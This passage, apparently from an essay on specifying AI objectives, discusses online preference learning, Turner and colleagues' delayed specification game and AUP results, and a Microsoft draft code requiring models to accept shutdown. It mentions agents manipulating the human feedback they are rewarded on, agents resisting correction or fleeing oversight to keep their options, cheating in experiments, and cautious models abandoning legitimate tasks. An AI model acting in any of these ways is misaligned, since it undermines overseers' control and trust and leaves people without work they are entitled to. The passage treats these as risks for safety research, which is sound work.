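A policy can also beat the baseline and still achieve little. Marklund and colleagues point out that consequentialist objectives are attractive because a designer could reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. A policy that stays close to random behaviour won't cure cancer. The calculation at λ = 0 works for any starting policy, including a capable pretrained model, which is what developers start from when they use a KL penalty or early stopping. But it then shows only a slight improvement on that model.

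### Learning the goal during the work

Marklund and colleagues would prefer a method that reduces the risk without limiting capability, and they suggest online preference learning as a candidate. With this method, the designer keeps updating the proxy while the agent works instead of fixing it in advance. People can give feedback on what they see the agent do, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of. It can also learn from its surroundings, since an intact vase in a busy room suggests that somebody wants it kept that way.

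In the toy problem with a million groups, for example, the designer could wait until the agent has discovered which group is attainable, then answer a question about that group alone instead of planning for every possible world. The lower limit on the information the designer has to supply would fall from 2.33 million bits to 2.33 bits.

The main drawbacks are delay and the demand on human attention. The grid agent could ask an engineer before changing each safety threshold, but it would then work at the engineer's pace, like Gwern's trading program with a human overseer. The agent can in principle still use any strategy that people would approve once they saw it, but somebody has to recognise the danger before the damage is done. An agent whose reward depends on people's answers also has a reason to influence those answers. Marklund and colleagues haven't proved that continual updating prevents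 catastrophe, and they list the question as a priority for research.

### Keeping options open

An agent can also prepare for a goal it will learn later. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) describes this as a delayed specification game. The agent starts with only a probability distribution over possible goals, and a person later reveals the true one. A restaurant does something similar when it gets ready to cook the dishes a customer is likely to order.

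Suppose the agent has a fixed probability p of learning the goal at each step. Turner and colleagues prove that, until then, it should act as if each state s earned

(1 − p) × (average reward for s) + p × (average of the best return from s),

where both averages are over the possible goals. The first term covers progress on the agent's best guess, and the second covers its ability to do well whatever the goal turns out to be. The sooner the agent expects to learn the goal, the more its options count.

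The agent should also plan with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ instead of γ. With γ = 0.996, the usual horizon is about 250 steps. If the agent has a 10% chance of learning the goal at each step (p = 0.1), the horizon falls to just under 10. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), calls this lower discount factor surprising. Here the shorter horizon doesn't make the agent less capable, because it is part of the best plan for an agent that expects new instructions soon. The more distant future still matters through the second term.

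Turner and colleagues used the game to evaluate AUP, the impact penalty based on what else an agent could achieve. In two small gridworlds, they trained one agent with the penalty and one without, then revealed a new goal at step 10 of 20. In the first gridworld, where an agent could push a crate irreversibly into a corner, the AUP agent did better than the ordinary agent on 78% of 1,000 random goals. In the second, where an agent could bump into a person, the AUP agent did better on only 49%, and they don't know why the results differ. The AUP agent scored far higher in both gridworlds when the revealed goal was to reach a target without the side effect. When they reversed that goal, so that the agent should have caused the side effect, the AUP agent did only slightly worse.

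The second term of the formula has a serious drawback, because an agent's average ability to achieve possible goals is essentially what Turner and colleagues called power in their work on power-seeking. The game assumes that the agent can't affect when the person reveals the goal, but Turner and colleagues warn that a real agent might resist correction to protect its options, or go somewhere people can't easily reach it. AUP partly avoids this problem by penalising gains in ability as well as losses, but they haven't shown that AUP solves their game.

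Waiting also makes the agent less capable, because much useful work is irreversible. The restaurant can chop onions before the customer arrives, but it can't cook every dish on the menu, so it will serve the customer later than a rival that guessed the order and started cooking. The designer still has to choose the probability distribution over goals, which Turner and colleagues admit is hard to specify. If the distribution omits what people really want, the agent may destroy the chance of achieving it.

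### Rules in words

Developers can also write down what a model must not do and rely on its understanding of language to handle cases the rules don't cover. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, released in draft for public consultation in September 2026, is an example. It ranks human control above capability and above finishing a task. It requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

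Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the draft has 37 pages and is meant to guide model development from 2027. At about 3,000 characters a page and eight bits a character, 37 pages hold less than a million bits. Even if every bit were informative, the draft alone couldn't supply the 2.33 million bits in the earlier example. How well it works depends on what the model has already learned about people from other text.

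The rule about failing a task needs much less information because it doesn't require a list of safe outcomes. It gives the model one fallback that is nearly always available, the case where the lower limit becomes small. But the fallback has to be safe. An agent that gives up halfway through an update to the grid's software might leave it worse than if the agent had never started.

Microsoft has accepted in principle that its approach will reduce what its models can do. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reported that the company would put human control first "at the expense of maximum capability". Nobody can yet measure how much capability the models would lose under the draft code, because Microsoft hasn't used it in training. Results from Shen's simulated workplace suggest that the loss can be small when a rule is clear and leaves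 enough room to do the job.

If the rules are vague, though, a cautious model may abandon tasks that it could have finished legitimately. For example, if a model can't install a software package and writes its own replacement, this could be a clever solution or a forbidden workaround, depending on why the installation failed. And a written rule doesn't guarantee obedience, as the cheating in Vaid's experiments showed.

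These approaches can work together. A grid agent that obeyed such rules wouldn't alter the simulator, so it would sometimes have to report that it had missed its target for outages. It could also ask the engineers which shutdowns they consider necessary, and leave the thresholds alone until they replied. For routine maintenance, waiting would lose the company some time but little else. In an emergency with only seconds to act, the agent can't wait for an answer, so somebody must have set the bounds in advance.
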